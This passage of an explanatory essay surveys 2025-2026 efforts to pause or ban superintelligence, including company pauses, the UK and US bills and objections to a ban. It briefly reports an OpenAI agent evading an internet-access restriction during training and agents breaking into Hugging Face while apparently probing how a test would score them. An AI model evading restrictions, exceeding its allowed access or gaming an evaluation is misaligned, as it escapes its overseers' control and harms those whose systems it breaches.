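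Governments sometimes agree quickly. Miailhe describes how, in 1985, they signed a convention on the ozone layer that set no limits on the chemicals that damage it. Seven weeks later, researchers reported a hole in the layer, and within about two years governments had a binding treaty. The chemicals had substitutes, so giving them up was much easier than giving up strong AI would be.

The claim that restraint "only delays" superintelligence also matters less than it seems, because Scher and colleagues are asking for a delay, so that researchers have time to learn how to control what they build. A ban that collapsed after 30 years might still have given them enough time.

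### The pauses and calls to slow down

In October 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely, along with strong public support. The signatories included Steve Bannon, who once advised Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who advised Barack Obama.

In 2026 the companies began to stop or delay some of their own work, although nobody had prohibited it. After its two-week pause in August, OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28. In September one of its agents evaded a restriction on internet access during training, and OpenAI announced a much broader pause for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Reuters reported that the company had also shelved the planned release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Anthropic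 paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and Meta delayed its Muse model for months.

These pauses show that a leading company can stop without collapsing, but not that it can stop for long or that its rivals will stop too.

In his September essay, Amodei proposed a more organised approach, with outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination across the industry, and eventually cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*, Amodei's second essay, in November, set out principles for legislation, including independent audits and measures to manage the pace of development.

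Miotti thinks Amodei's proposal misses the point. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, he argues that developing superintelligence more slowly does nothing to reduce the danger once it exists. That is too strong, because extra time helps if researchers use it to work out how to make superintelligence safe. But Amodei's proposal does let the companies keep working towards superintelligence.

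On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's superintelligence laboratory, wrote that superintelligence "is arriving". TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* reports that he also criticised the "lazy" assumption that it is inevitable and that the only task is to make it safe. The next day he added that "this path is not inevitable", according to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026). He mentioned Meta's delay of Muse and Zuckerberg's call for companies to spend most of their compute on serving customers rather than on AI that improves itself.

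Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician quoted by Common Dreams, noted that Wang hadn't said Meta would slow down or that the government should force it to. Wang's statement is still useful evidence against the idea that strong AI must arrive whatever anyone chooses, since he has little to gain by admitting that his company has a choice.

### The bills in London and Washington

On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence in the United Kingdom. The bill defines superintelligence by the harm it could do rather than by comparing machines with people. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the definition, which covers a system that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert" the human authorities.

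A regulator can't test for this before the system exists, and testing it afterwards may be too late. The bill therefore also provides for monitoring and restricting "precursors", the resources somebody could use to build such a system. Its effect would depend largely on which resources ministers counted as precursors.

More than 70 MPs and peers asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's bill, but the government said a ban wasn't the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, wrote that ministers were considering narrower measures on national security. The bill was due for its second reading on 13 November. MPs had probably not debated it by 18 November, because Davies (2026) wrote that day, in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced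 AI*, that the first debate on the subject was still to come.

Less drastic proposals have more support. Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that a committee of MPs wants a regulator with the power to pause high-risk training. Burnham told MPs on 30 November that AI was at a "tipping point". He wants the G20 countries to sign a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims for the compact, which don't include a ban: human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit.

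In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar put forward a tougher bill in September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could be forced to close.

What a ban would cover depends heavily on how it defines superintelligence. The summary in Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. That covers strong AI, and a strict judge might apply it to models already on sale. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* gives a narrower definition, which requires the system to be superior to humans in most domains.

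The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass the Congress of the time, which Republicans controlled. After the November elections, Sanders appealed to what he called "the new Democratic majority" to pass a ban. Such a majority improves the ban's chances of getting a vote, but a president could still veto it, and Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override the veto.

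Trump opposes slowing down. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) quotes him as saying that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". It also reports that the American government's AI testing centre gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

His administration has nevertheless shown that it can stop a company. Earlier in 2026, according to Miotti, it used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, and Anthropic had to switch them off. The ban didn't last, and it affected models already in use rather than training. But it suggests that the government already has some of the power to stop AI development and mainly lacks the will.

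### The case against a ban

A writer who has worked with computers since nearly the start of the industry replied to Miotti in Persuasion and called proposals like his unrealistic and ineffectual. The writer supports regulation, including government testing and approval of the most powerful systems, but thinks people who fear superintelligence have misdescribed the danger.

One objection is that intelligence isn't a single quantity that we can measure and compare. A program may pass a bar exam and still be unfit to practise law. This is a good objection to a law that bans machines for exceeding "human intelligence", and it applies to the American bill. It is weaker against the draft treaty, which relies on a count of FLOP, and against Sobel's bill, which relies on what a system could do to the authorities.

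The writer also doubts that AI could keep improving itself without limit. Programs have helped to write other programs since the first high-level languages, and almost every process of improvement eventually levels off. Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate for 2026 gives this some support. But levelling off is reassuring only if it happens early enough. Chess programs may also reach a limit one day, but they are already far better than any person.

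The reply is also scornful of the idea that machines will form their own goals and decide to exterminate us. Nobody has shown that this will happen. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face weren't told to, and METR, which investigated, found that they mainly seemed to be trying to work out how the test would score them. A system can do serious damage while pursuing a fairly ordinary goal that somebody gave it. It is much less clear how far such damage is from a threat to everyone alive, and science fiction may well make the gap look smaller than it is.

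The most serious objection to a ban is that people would lose the benefits of the AI it prevents. AI that could help someone design a deadly virus might also help design a vaccine against it, or protect power grids and food supplies. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would sacrifice some benefits, impose costs on industry and give governments powers they could abuse. They reply that existing models and specialised tools would remain, and that without a treaty one company's leaders might control the most powerful technology ever built.

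If the sceptics are right that nobody is about to build superintelligence, people would lose very little from a ban that applied only to it. But a limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP would stop developers from training many useful models that are nowhere near superintelligence, and people would have to do without them even if the danger turned out to be imaginary.
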